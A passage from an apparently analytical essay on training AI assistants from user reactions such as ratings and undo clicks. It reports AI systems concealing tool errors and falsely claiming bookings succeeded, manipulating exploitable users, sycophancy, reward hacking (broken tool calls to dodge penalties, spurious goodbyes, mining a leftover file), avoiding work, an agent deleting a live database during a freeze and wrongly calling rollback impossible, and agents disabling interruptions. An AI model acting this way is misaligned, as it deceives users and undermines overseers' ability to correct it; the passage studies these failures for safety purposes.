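| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were barely more correct than before, so the rise in approval came mostly from people accepting more mistakes. When answering questions, the trained models made up more convincing evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently.

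The question-answering result has not held up well. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut the passages so short that about 87% of them lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model was never given the passages. The model being trained therefore had little opportunity to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct.

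In a repeat of the experiment with the general reward model, a newer language model and full passages, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose, and the reward hacking disappeared. With the same newer model but cut passages, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original finding seems fragile. However, the repeat covered only one of the three setups and did not include the tests with people.

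*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on a forum, includes a reply from the original team. They argue that developers with limited computing power commonly cut long inputs, and that a reward model without the passage imitates people who don't have time to read it. This is a poor defense of the claim that ordinary RLHF misleads people, because a careful developer would fix both problems. But the second argument does describe many users of AI assistants, who often keep work they had no time to check. Together, the two experiments suggest that a model learns to give correct answers if the feedback can distinguish them from wrong ones, and may otherwise learn to be convincing.

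The programming result is more relevant to reversals and has held up better. In a pilot, evaluators mostly checked programs by writing a few simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the set. A programmer who runs a couple of quick tests and undoes whatever fails would give almost the same reward. After training, incorrect programs often passed all the evaluators' own tests and were harder to read. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27% of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58%, but only the trained model's program passed every test its evaluator wrote.

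Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain their mistakes. But there were only 10 evaluators, and the study's code truncated about a third of the programming problems too. The critics would be somewhat surprised if the truncation explained most of the effect, but nobody has fixed it and rerun this part.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025), a later paper, reports a similar pattern. RLHF increased the number of answers with a perfect rating by 48%, while all four kinds of misleading language measured became more common on a shopping benchmark. On a benchmark of political questions, the increases in misleading language ranged from about 4% to 10%.

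### A booking assistant that learned to lie

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment closest to training on users' reactions, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They simulated the cycle in which a company releases an assistant, collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, trains on them and releases the updated version. The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. In most settings, another copy of the same model played the user and rated each answer from 1 to 10. In every round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model on both groups with KTO and used the updated model in the next round.

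In one setting, users asked the assistant to book flights, hotels, restaurants or events, but the booking tool always returned an error that the user couldn't see. The assistant's rating tended to fall if it mentioned the error, and within a few rounds it largely stopped doing so. Instead, it claimed that the booking had succeeded, carried on as if it had never tried to book, or suggested that the user might not want to book after all.

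Claiming success lowers $n$, because the user has no reason to look for a problem. Discouraging the booking is closer to lowering $w$, because a user who no longer wants the trip won't mind that the assistant failed to book it.

Williams and colleagues also had models write out their reasoning before answering. In one conversation, a search for flights from San Francisco to Bali failed. The original model planned to apologize for the error. The model trained on ratings planned to describe Bali's beaches instead, and wrote, "Mentioning the error is not helpful." That sentence suggests deliberate concealment, though a model's written reasoning doesn't necessarily reflect what caused its answer. The researchers found that the reasoning tended to justify whatever training had rewarded, often by appealing to the user's own good.

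In other settings, models behaved worse. They encouraged users who wanted to gamble, take drugs or steal, and agreed with political views however extreme. Similar behavior appeared in Gemma models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to one small model. Some of it also spread between tasks. A model trained only on conversations about risky personal decisions consistently lied about bookings when tested on booking tasks.

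### Exploiting a small minority

Williams and colleagues tested whether feedback from a few easily misled users can make a chatbot harmful when everyone else gives sensible feedback. They simulated conversations between a therapy chatbot and two kinds of user. Most users gave high ratings to answers that discouraged harmful behavior. The exploitable users gave high ratings to answers that encouraged it, and the chatbot received notes describing them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

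A majority of ordinary users doesn't protect an exploitable minority. Suppose that 98% of users rate responsible advice 8 and harmful advice 3, and the other 2%, who are exploitable, do the opposite. Giving everyone responsible advice earns an average rating of 7.9, and giving everyone harmful advice earns 3.1. A model that gives each group the advice it rates highly earns 8, which is only slightly better than 7.9 but is still the maximum. The majority's ratings don't penalize this strategy, because it doesn't change the answers the majority receives.

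The model also learned to target exploitable users without notes about gullibility. In another test, the only difference in the notes was that exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model used this to tell them apart. When the first messages gave no clue, the model still identified exploitable users during the conversation, but less accurately. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% with the others.

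If a developer trained on undo clicks, this kind of targeting would barely change the overall undo rate. Suppose users reverse 10% of outputs, and training teaches the assistant to talk a susceptible 2% of users out of every reversal. The overall rate would fall only to 9.8%, and the developer would probably welcome this small improvement without investigating it.

### Safeguards that partly failed

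Williams and colleagues tried two ways to keep the benefits of user feedback without the harm. The first was to mix examples of safe behavior into every round of training. This did little to prevent the harmful behavior, even when the examples made up up to 75% of the data, but it improved the models' scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Those tests missed much of the problem, because models often scored about the same as before training even when they had learned to exploit every user.

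The other safeguard used a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm but sometimes made it subtler. The booking assistant stopped claiming it had made bookings and became more likely to steer people away from booking. In the Bali example, the version trained with the filter planned to suggest other dates or destinations.

The filter failed on bookings even though the researchers let it see the errors and told it that hiding them was deceptive. A filter can check a false claim of success against the record, but a warning about the weather in New York may be true, so the filter would have to judge why the assistant brought it up. For therapy and politics, the filter recognized most of the harmful answers, but the models still learned to be harmful from the borderline cases it let through.

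### What simulated users can show

Williams and colleagues show that if users reward concealment, a simple training method can quickly teach it to a model, even one that has already had safety training. This result was not guaranteed, because training could reinforce concealing answers only after the model had produced some by chance.

Their experiments can't show how often real users reward concealment. The instructions for the simulated user in the booking task included the sentence "The user doesn't like errors." Real people also dislike errors, but many would rather hear about one than arrive at the airport without a ticket. The assistant was also told that users wouldn't know about an error unless it mentioned one, which made it easier for the assistant to discover concealment as a strategy. It was told not to give ticket details without a successful search, but training overrode that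 instruction. The tool failed every time, so the assistant could never earn a good rating by making a booking. A real assistant usually can, so training can reinforce that instead of lying.

The simulated conversations were also very short. The booking task allowed only two exchanges, so the simulated user never reached the travel date and had no chance to withdraw a good rating. The experiment is therefore a fair test of immediate feedback, but it can't show much about feedback that arrives weeks later. The researchers acknowledge that parts of the setup are unrealistic and say they wanted to show that such behavior can emerge, not to measure how common it is.

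### Persuasion in a real product

Persuasion lowers $w$, the chance that someone who has noticed a problem wants it reversed. Suppose the project manager sees that the assistant has promised a client a discount without her approval. The assistant explains that discounts build loyalty, and she lets the offer stand. The log contains one fewer reversal whether the explanation stopped her from cancelling a good discount or persuaded her to keep one that loses money.

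Persuasion can also remove the regret itself. A user who never notices a problem would regret it if they found out, but the manager already knows about the discount and now thinks it was wise. A developer would learn no more by asking her whether she had any regrets than by counting her undo clicks.

Some evidence from a real product suggests that training on users' reactions can push an assistant in this direction. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on April 27 and began to restore the previous version the next day.

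The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes that this change and others, including changes to memory and newer training data, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

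The evidence doesn't establish that thumbs-up data made ChatGPT sycophantic. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, each of the changes had looked beneficial alone, and the company hasn't published a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the ratings. Users approved more of conversations in which Claude risked disempowering them, which makes the explanation more plausible, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which preference data can make a model more sycophantic.

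The way the update passed its tests is at least as worrying. OpenAI had tried the new model on a small number of users, whose ratings and behavior suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive user results. It later called this the wrong decision. The user test wasn't an independent check, because it relied partly on the same kind of rating that the model had been trained to earn. A developer that trains a model to cause fewer reversals and then checks it by counting reversals will have the same problem.

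In a more controlled test at Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025) trained versions of the Meta AI chatbot to earn heart-shaped "Love" reactions, which users gave to about one message in 1,000. Training also rewarded helpfulness and safety, and the versions differed only in how much weight it gave to Love reactions. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

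| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often react with a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The version with the highest weight learned to say goodbye when the conversation wasn't over, sometimes in every message. Both versions trained on reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

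Love reactions had looked like a very good signal before this training. Across 10 earlier models that hadn't been trained on them, Han and colleagues could predict the real reaction rate from their reward model's scores with a correlation of 0.95. Users who gave more of these reactions on their first day were also more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. Reward hacking still occurred once a model was trained to increase the reactions. Reversals could lose their link to quality in the same way.

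### From ratings to undo clicks

The GPT-4o update and most of these experiments used ratings or comparisons, and the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues used simple tests. None of them trained a model on undo clicks, so we can only infer whether their results apply to reversals. The argument that they do seems strong for concealment and weaker for flattery.

The theory of concealment also applies to undo signals because it depends only on people judging what they can see. In the installation example, suppose the user loses 1 unit by undoing the installation and 4 by keeping one that has visibly failed. By the threshold rule, they undo it. If the failure is hidden, they lose 5 by keeping the installation, but they see an empty log and expect to lose only 0.5, so they keep it. If the agent starts hiding its errors, the reversal rate falls from 50% to zero, even though half of the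 installations still fail and each failure now does more damage.

Undo data may even reward concealment more than ratings do. An assistant earns a thumbs-up or a heart only if it pleases a user enough that they react, but it avoids an undo whenever the user does nothing, which is what users usually do. An assistant that hides an error and writes a dull report might get no thumbs-up but would get the best possible score for reversals.

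Targeting should also occur when models are trained on reversals. A model usually has no information about individual paid annotators, so it can learn only what works on them as a group. But reversals come from users whose past conversations and preferences the assistant may have stored, and the test with favorite colors showed that almost any stable difference between users can serve as a cue for whom to target.

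Flattery is probably less likely to stop users from undoing bad work than to raise their ratings of it, at least where the work has a clear purpose. A mistaken thumbs-up has no consequences for the user, but a programmer who keeps broken code because the assistant praised it still has a program that doesn't run. Persuasion is a bigger risk for advice, writing and personal decisions, where users have no test to run and may hear only the assistant's opinion of the result.

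A longer observation window would also help more with lies than with persuasion. The traveler whose booking doesn't exist will find out at the airport at the latest, and the developer could then receive a complaint or a refund demand. If the assistant instead talked the traveler out of going, there is no ticket to cancel and probably nothing to complain about.

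## Avoiding blame by not acting, and actions that cannot be undone

An assistant can avoid reversals by doing nothing, because users can't undo an email it never wrote. It can also take actions that users can't undo, which lowers the last of the four factors in the reversal rate, the chance that a user who wants a reversal carries it out. When Cursor trained its model on real users' reactions, it found the model avoiding work. There is less evidence that training teaches models to take irreversible actions, but the incentive is easy to show.

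### How Cursor trains Composer

Composer is the model behind Cursor's programming agent. Developers usually train such models on simulated programming tasks, which can imitate a user's computer quite well but not the user. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes training Composer on real sessions as well.

Cursor releases a version of Composer, collects billions of tokens from people's interactions with it, turns their responses into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then checks that the new version isn't worse before releasing it. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

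The speed matters because reactions to an old version may concern behavior that the current version no longer shows. Jackson and colleagues say that training on old data would also make it easier to push a behavior past the point where it helps. The rewards are noisy, so each update needs a lot of data. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an engineer from Cursor's infrastructure partner explains that a real user provides only one attempt at a task, while a simulation allows 16 or 128.

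Cursor tested the method on users of Composer 1.5. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and the agent responded 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, but few other results on this kind of training come from users of a real product. In its post, Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error and doesn't specify whether the percentages are relative. If they are relative, and 60% of edits stayed before, about 61.4% stayed afterwards.

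The share of edits that users keep can rise even when they get less useful code. Suppose an agent makes 100 edits and users keep 60. A new version skips the 10 riskiest edits, of which users would have kept only 2. Users now keep 58 edits out of 90, so the rate rises from 60% to 64% while the amount of useful code falls. Cursor's comparison gives the rate but not the number of edits. The drop in dissatisfied messages suggests that skipped edits don't fully explain the higher rate, because people who wanted code and didn't get it may well complain. But Composer did learn to skip risky edits at one point in its training.

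### Broken tool calls and unnecessary questions

Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid call, since such a call resembles a technical fault more than bad programming. As a result, Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward.

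Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns −1, and Composer has a 30% chance of completing a task. A real attempt earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average. An example with a broken call is discarded and doesn't change the model, which in the simplest form of reinforcement learning is the same as a reward of zero. A broken call therefore earns more on average than a real attempt on any task that the model fails more than half the time.

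Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also receives −1, a real attempt is better whenever it has any chance of success. Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate, but training could also produce them without any planning by the model.

Discarding other kinds of data can cause similar trouble. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) cites a study in which researchers discarded attempts that ran past the length limit, and the model's outputs then grew too quickly. Cursor saw no benefit from discarding such attempts in small tests and decided against it. A developer who removes refusals from a log of regenerations before training could create the same kind of loophole, because training would penalize a poor attempt but not a refusal.

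Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward was based on the edits it made, so it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor wanted Composer to ask when a request was ambiguous, as a good programmer does. But Jackson and colleagues say that a quirk in the reward meant the incentive to ask never reversed, and that editing would have fallen steeply if they hadn't intervened. They noticed the problem while monitoring Composer's behavior and changed the reward to stabilize that behavior.

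They don't explain the quirk or the new reward. A reward that penalized bad edits but gave nothing for good ones would have this effect. If a rejected edit scores −1, an edit with a 95% chance of surviving scores −0.05 on average, while a question scores 0. The model would do best by never editing anything. Training only on undo clicks would create this incentive.

Meta's chatbot, by contrast, asked about half as many follow-up questions when Han and colleagues rewarded it for heart reactions. Neither model was learning how many questions users needed, so a developer has to test for errors in both directions. Cursor tests whether its model leaves code alone when the user has only asked a question, but a model that never edits would pass that test.

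### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk when training on real use, because a model can exploit any weakness in how the company collects feedback and turns it into rewards. But they argue that it is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users who need working code are less forgiving, so each attempt to cheat in effect becomes a bug report.

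Training on real sessions avoids a problem that arises in simulations. Cursor's research lead told Sequoia Capital that models can sometimes recognize a simulated environment and try tricks there that they don't use in production. In simulated training for a later model, Cursor deleted features from programs and asked the model to rebuild them. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the model once found a leftover file and extracted part of the deleted code's definition from it. That might satisfy a test without showing that the model could do the job.

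However, users' objections alone didn't correct either of Composer's failures. Cursor was discarding the examples with broken calls, so any complaints about them had no effect on the model. Unnecessary questions may have annoyed users, but the reward still favored asking them, and Cursor caught the problem only through monitoring. The post's argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, which is the hardest part to get right.

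Users also object only to what they notice, and some will stop using the product instead of objecting. Cursor's research lead said that people who don't want to use a bad model won't give any feedback on it. Composer currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so that feedback can't reflect a fault that appears a week later. Cursor expects this to change as agents take on longer jobs and users judge finished results, which will make feedback less frequent but clearer. For now, real users probably make obvious cheating easier to catch, but there is little reason to think they do the same for hidden faults.

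### When silence is the right choice

Sometimes a model is most useful when it does nothing. Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and, if it is confident enough, shows a suggestion that the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. Wrong suggestions are distracting, and sometimes the code so far doesn't contain enough information for anyone to predict the next edit.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how a reward can teach a model when to stay silent. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If $p$ is the chance that the programmer accepts, a suggestion earns on average

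$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model should therefore show a suggestion only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance earns −0.15. (Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also takes account of a suggestion's size.)

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Unlike the Composer results, these figures include both the number of suggestions and the acceptance rate, so we can check whether the model was just avoiding difficult cases. If both changes are relative and the two models had the same opportunities to make suggestions, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if programmers used to accept 30 suggestions out of 100, they would now accept about 30 out of 79, and rejections would fall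 from 70 to about 49. The new model seems to make fewer suggestions without losing many that programmers wanted.

More generally, if an accepted action earns $g$ and a rejected one costs $\ell$, acting is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{\ell}{g+\ell}$$

For Tab, this threshold is 25%. If a developer counts only undos, $g$ is zero and the threshold rises to 100%, so no action with any risk of being undone is worth taking. Rewarding good work lowers the threshold.

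A reward of zero for doing nothing also suits Tab better than Composer, because the programmer carries on typing when Tab shows nothing, whereas a bug remains if Composer is asked to fix it and doesn't.

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a third-party imitation of Tab's training that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't accept it within 10 seconds. But training on undos counts an action as approved if the user doesn't undo it, so the model is rewarded for anything that makes undoing difficult.

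### Actions that users can't take back

Suppose an assistant handles 100 emails for the project manager, 10 of which she would regret. It can show her each draft, send immediately and give her 30 seconds to cancel, or send everything while she is asleep. To remove the incentive to do nothing, the developer gives 1 point for every email that goes out and takes away 1 for every email she stops. She stops only emails she would regret.

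| What the assistant does | Emails she stops | Regretted emails that go out | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows her a draft first | 9 | 1 | 82 |
| Sends immediately with 30 seconds to cancel | 6 | 4 | 88 |
| Sends while she is asleep | 0 | 10 | 100 |

The assistant scores highest for the option the user regrets most. Counting only the emails the user stops would produce the same ranking. Rewarding work that people keep can therefore stop a model from learning to do nothing, but it also rewards work that people keep only because they have no choice.

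A harmful action can also escape reversal when it is bundled with a useful one. Suppose a programming agent fixes a bug, which saves the user 30 minutes, and also rewrites a configuration file, which will waste 10. If the user can undo the changes separately, they will keep the fix and restore the file. If they can only undo both together, they will keep both, because undoing them would lose 30 minutes to save 10, and the log will contain no reversal. This bundling can happen without bad intent. For instance, rewinding Claude Code to an earlier prompt undoes every change it has tracked since then, good and bad.

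Hard-to-find changes work in much the same way. Suppose an agent changes a setting, and the user later notices that some notifications have stopped arriving. The user wants them back, but finding the right setting would take 20 minutes, and the missing notifications will waste only 15 minutes of their time. By the threshold rule, the user leaves the setting alone, so the developer doesn't see that they wanted to reverse the change.

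None of the experiments described so far tested whether training on undos teaches a model to prefer actions that cannot be undone. The closest evidence comes from a much simpler setting in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, where Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) trained two types of agent to cross a small grid. On the shorter route, the agent had to push a box into a corner, where nobody could move it back, while a longer route left the box movable. Both types of agent ignored whether the box could be moved back, because their reward didn't depend on it. If agents ignore reversibility when preserving it takes only a few extra steps, they seem unlikely to preserve it when doing so directly lowers their reward.

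Penalizing irreversible effects is difficult. A common proposal was to penalize the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Leike and colleagues point out that this may encourage the agent not to pursue its goal, or to restore the original outcome after achieving it. An agent penalized this way for emailing a client might not send the email, or might send it and then ask the client to ignore it.

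These problems matter more now that assistants act outside the chat window. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports that OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can make travel arrangements. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that one tester's Dot declined a radio show's invitation because it clashed with his schedule. That seems to have been the right decision, but if it had been wrong, the show might have found another guest before he noticed. Meta's rival agent, Muse, also handles purchases, and Meta plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions, which gives the company its own reason to want sales to go through.

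Asking for approval first avoids many of these problems. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television the user bought is now $300 cheaper and starts a refund request once the user approves. But if a developer counted each refusal as a reversal, the agent would score better by asking less often. None of this shows that OpenAI or Meta trains its agents on reversals.

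### When an agent says that undoing is impossible

A user who believes an action is permanent may not try to undo it. This nearly happened in July 2025 to Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur testing Replit's programming agent. The agent deleted a live database during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes, according to Fortune (2025). The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

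According to Lemkin's posts, quoted by LatestLY, the agent then told him that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin seems to have believed it at first, but the rollback worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback feature that covered database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the company had backups. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and developing a mode in which the agent can only plan.

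Nobody has shown that training caused the false statement. Lemkin thought the agent might have made it up or not known about the recovery options. The agent also admitted deleting the data and called this a catastrophic failure, which isn't what we would expect from a model that had learned to escape blame. The simplest explanation is probably that it didn't know how Replit's rollback worked.

The case still shows how training could reinforce an honest mistake. If Lemkin had accepted the agent's answer, a log of rollbacks would have contained no reversal, even though he badly regretted what the agent had just done. A developer training on that log would have treated the answer as part of a successful session and made similar answers more likely.

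### What should an agent learn from an interruption?

Orseau and Armstrong studied a similar problem before today's assistants existed, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). They imagine a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person has to shut it down and carry it back in, so it earns nothing.

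If we ignore the time it takes to go outside, the outdoor work now earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay in and sort boxes even though the outdoor work is more important. It learns this from the reward it loses when interrupted, without any added penalty. Penalizing it for interruptions would only make it more reluctant to go out.

Their solution is to make the agent learn as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. Some training methods already do this. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both estimate the value of an action from the immediate reward $r$ and the value $Q$ of what the agent does next. They update that estimate towards

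$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}})$$

where $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ is how much the future counts. Q-learning assumes that the agent will take the best available action $a'$. Sarsa uses the action that the agent really takes, $a_{\text{next}}$, even if a person forced it.

Suppose the best next action is worth 10, but half the time a person steps in and forces one worth 0. With $\gamma$ close to 1 and no immediate reward, Sarsa estimates the situation's value at about 5, and Q-learning at about 10. Only Sarsa gives the agent a reason to avoid places where people might interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense, as long as interruptions leave the agent enough chances to explore. They also prove that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible.

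Leike and colleagues tested the idea on another grid. The agent had to pass through a cell where it had a 50% chance of being stopped, but it could take a detour to press a button that disabled the interruptions. An agent that learned from its own current behavior, as Sarsa does, learned to press the button. An agent trained with a method closer to Q-learning didn't, although the researchers had to change its code so that it learned from the action forced on it instead of the one it had chosen.

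These proofs don't carry over directly to AI assistants. Cursor trains both Tab and Composer with policy gradients, which adjust the model's behavior directly instead of estimating values as Q-learning does. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether such methods can easily be made safe, and Leike and colleagues say only that it is sometimes possible. Deleting interrupted sessions isn't a reliable fix either. Orseau and Armstrong warn in a footnote that this is also likely to bias training, and ten years later Composer exploited a similar gap in its training data.

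The bigger difficulty is that this work assumes the designers have already written a correct reward, so an interruption reveals nothing about whether the robot is doing the right job. The remedy in *Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017) is roughly to update the agent as if it had received exactly the reward it expected. But developers of AI assistants learn what users want partly from interruptions. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, about a third of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections.

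Suppose the project manager stops her assistant every time it starts to offer a client a discount. If the developer penalizes interruptions, the assistant may stop offering discounts, but it may also learn to send the email before she can react. If the developer removes the effect of interruptions from training, they won't teach the assistant to evade her or to stop offering discounts.

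## Ways to use the signals without rewarding suppression

A developer can use each of the manager's interruptions to update an estimate of what she wants, without penalizing the interruption. In theory, the assistant then gains nothing by preventing interruptions. Other designs remove the reward for influencing users, keep reversals out of training, or put the undo button beyond the model's control. Each design addresses only some kinds of signal suppression, so a developer also needs to ask users directly about regret.

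### A reversal as evidence

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes a robot and a person who can switch it off. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person decide. It aims to do what is best for the person but is uncertain what that is.

Suppose the manager's assistant has drafted an email offering a client a discount. It estimates a 70% chance that the offer is worth 10 to her and a 30% chance that it will cost her 20. Sending the email immediately is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average, and dropping it is worth 0. If the assistant shows her the draft and she always decides correctly, she will send the good offers and stop the bad ones, which is worth 7. Asking her therefore gains 6 over the next best option. In general, the gain is

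$$\Delta = \min\big\{\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\big\}$$

where $U$ is the value of the action to the person. The gain is never negative if the person decides rationally, and it is positive whenever the action might be either good or bad. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone, even when it is fairly confident in its plan.

This works only because the person's decision is informative. If the assistant treated the manager's decision as a coin toss, showing her the draft would be worth 0.5, and sending it immediately would look better. Scoring reversals has a similar effect because it rewards sending emails before she can stop them.

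*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) applies similar reasoning to agents that can interfere with their own reward. In its example, an agent is supposed to collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks until the agent visits the user, who corrects the function. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent gets the most reward by changing the function itself so that both rocks and diamonds are rewarded. An agent that treats the correction as evidence about the intended reward visits the user first, if it considers the user trustworthy.

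In a reversal log, the difference between counting undos and estimating what they imply about quality matters most when users don't undo an output. Suppose 20% of outputs are bad, and users who can see what happened undo 80% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. An output they keep then has about a 5% chance of being bad. If the assistant hides what happened, users undo 10% of both kinds, so a kept output still has a 20% chance of being bad. Counting undos rewards this concealment because the overall undo rate falls from 24% to 10%. A developer who estimates the chance that a kept output is bad avoids rewarding it, because when the assistant hides what happened, a missing undo is no evidence that the output was good.

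### What this approach assumes

Everitt and colleagues show that, under three assumptions, an agent of this kind has no reason to influence the user's feedback except to make it more informative. The feedback must affect the world only through the agent's later actions, it must contain no information about how the world works, and the reward must not depend on the feedback itself. A developer can satisfy the third assumption by not scoring reversals. But an undo breaks the first, because it also changes the user's file. An assistant certain that its edit was good would have a reason to prevent the undo just to keep the edit in place.

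The developer also has to specify how likely people are to undo good and bad outputs, since this can't be inferred from the log alone. Everitt and colleagues warn that the usual formula, which assumes a roughly rational user, doesn't cover feedback that the agent has tampered with. If the formula is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction. It may also go too far in seeking information. Their extreme example is an agent that forcefully interrogates the user.

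Real people also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. But the same reasoning can lead an overconfident assistant to bypass a competent adult. Suppose the manager makes the wrong decision one time in five. With the original estimates, showing her the draft is still worth 4.4, compared with 1 for sending it immediately. If the assistant is instead 95% sure that the offer is good, showing her the draft is worth 7.4 and sending it immediately is worth 8.5, so it won't ask.

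*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise concludes that when the person isn't fully rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. But developers can't make an assistant as uncertain as possible, because it would be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows when the robot has more actions to choose from, which is a problem for general-purpose assistants.

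An assistant can also be justified in bypassing the user when the two have different information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows which of two operating systems the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which system the deletion code works on. The table shows the value of running the code in each of the four equally likely cases.

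| User's system | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

The best assistant sometimes acts without permission, even though it wants the same outcome as the user and the user is perfectly rational. If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code, the average rises to 1.75.

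### An assistant that learns from corrections

The best practical test of this approach is *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of Minecraft without showing it the plans. There were more than $10^{400}$ possible plans. The reward was 1 for each correct change to a block and −1 for each incorrect one, whether the person or the assistant made it.

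A standard reinforcement learning method did badly. Most of the assistant's early changes were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing, much as Composer learned to avoid risky edits. Laidlaw and colleagues instead trained a network to predict the plan and the person's next actions, then used these predictions to choose what to build. When the assistant made the walls too tall and the person removed one block, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

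In simulation, the assistant built about a quarter of each house and reduced the simulated person's actions from 245 to 179. Real participants rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for a human expert.

This shows that an assistant can learn from someone undoing its work without treating the undo as a penalty. However, training used the true plan to calculate the reward, which the developer of a general assistant doesn't have. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest simulating users with known tasks and having another model judge whether the assistant completed them. For code, hidden tests could be used instead, so the assistant would be rewarded for fixing bugs that the user never noticed. They haven't tried either, and the first would bring back the problem of AI judges that miss errors.

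### Removing the reward for influencing users

A developer could continue to score reversals but ignore any improvement that comes from changing the user's mind. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to do this for anything they call delicate, meaning that it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for. People's political beliefs are one example. In simplified form, the score for an action $a$ is

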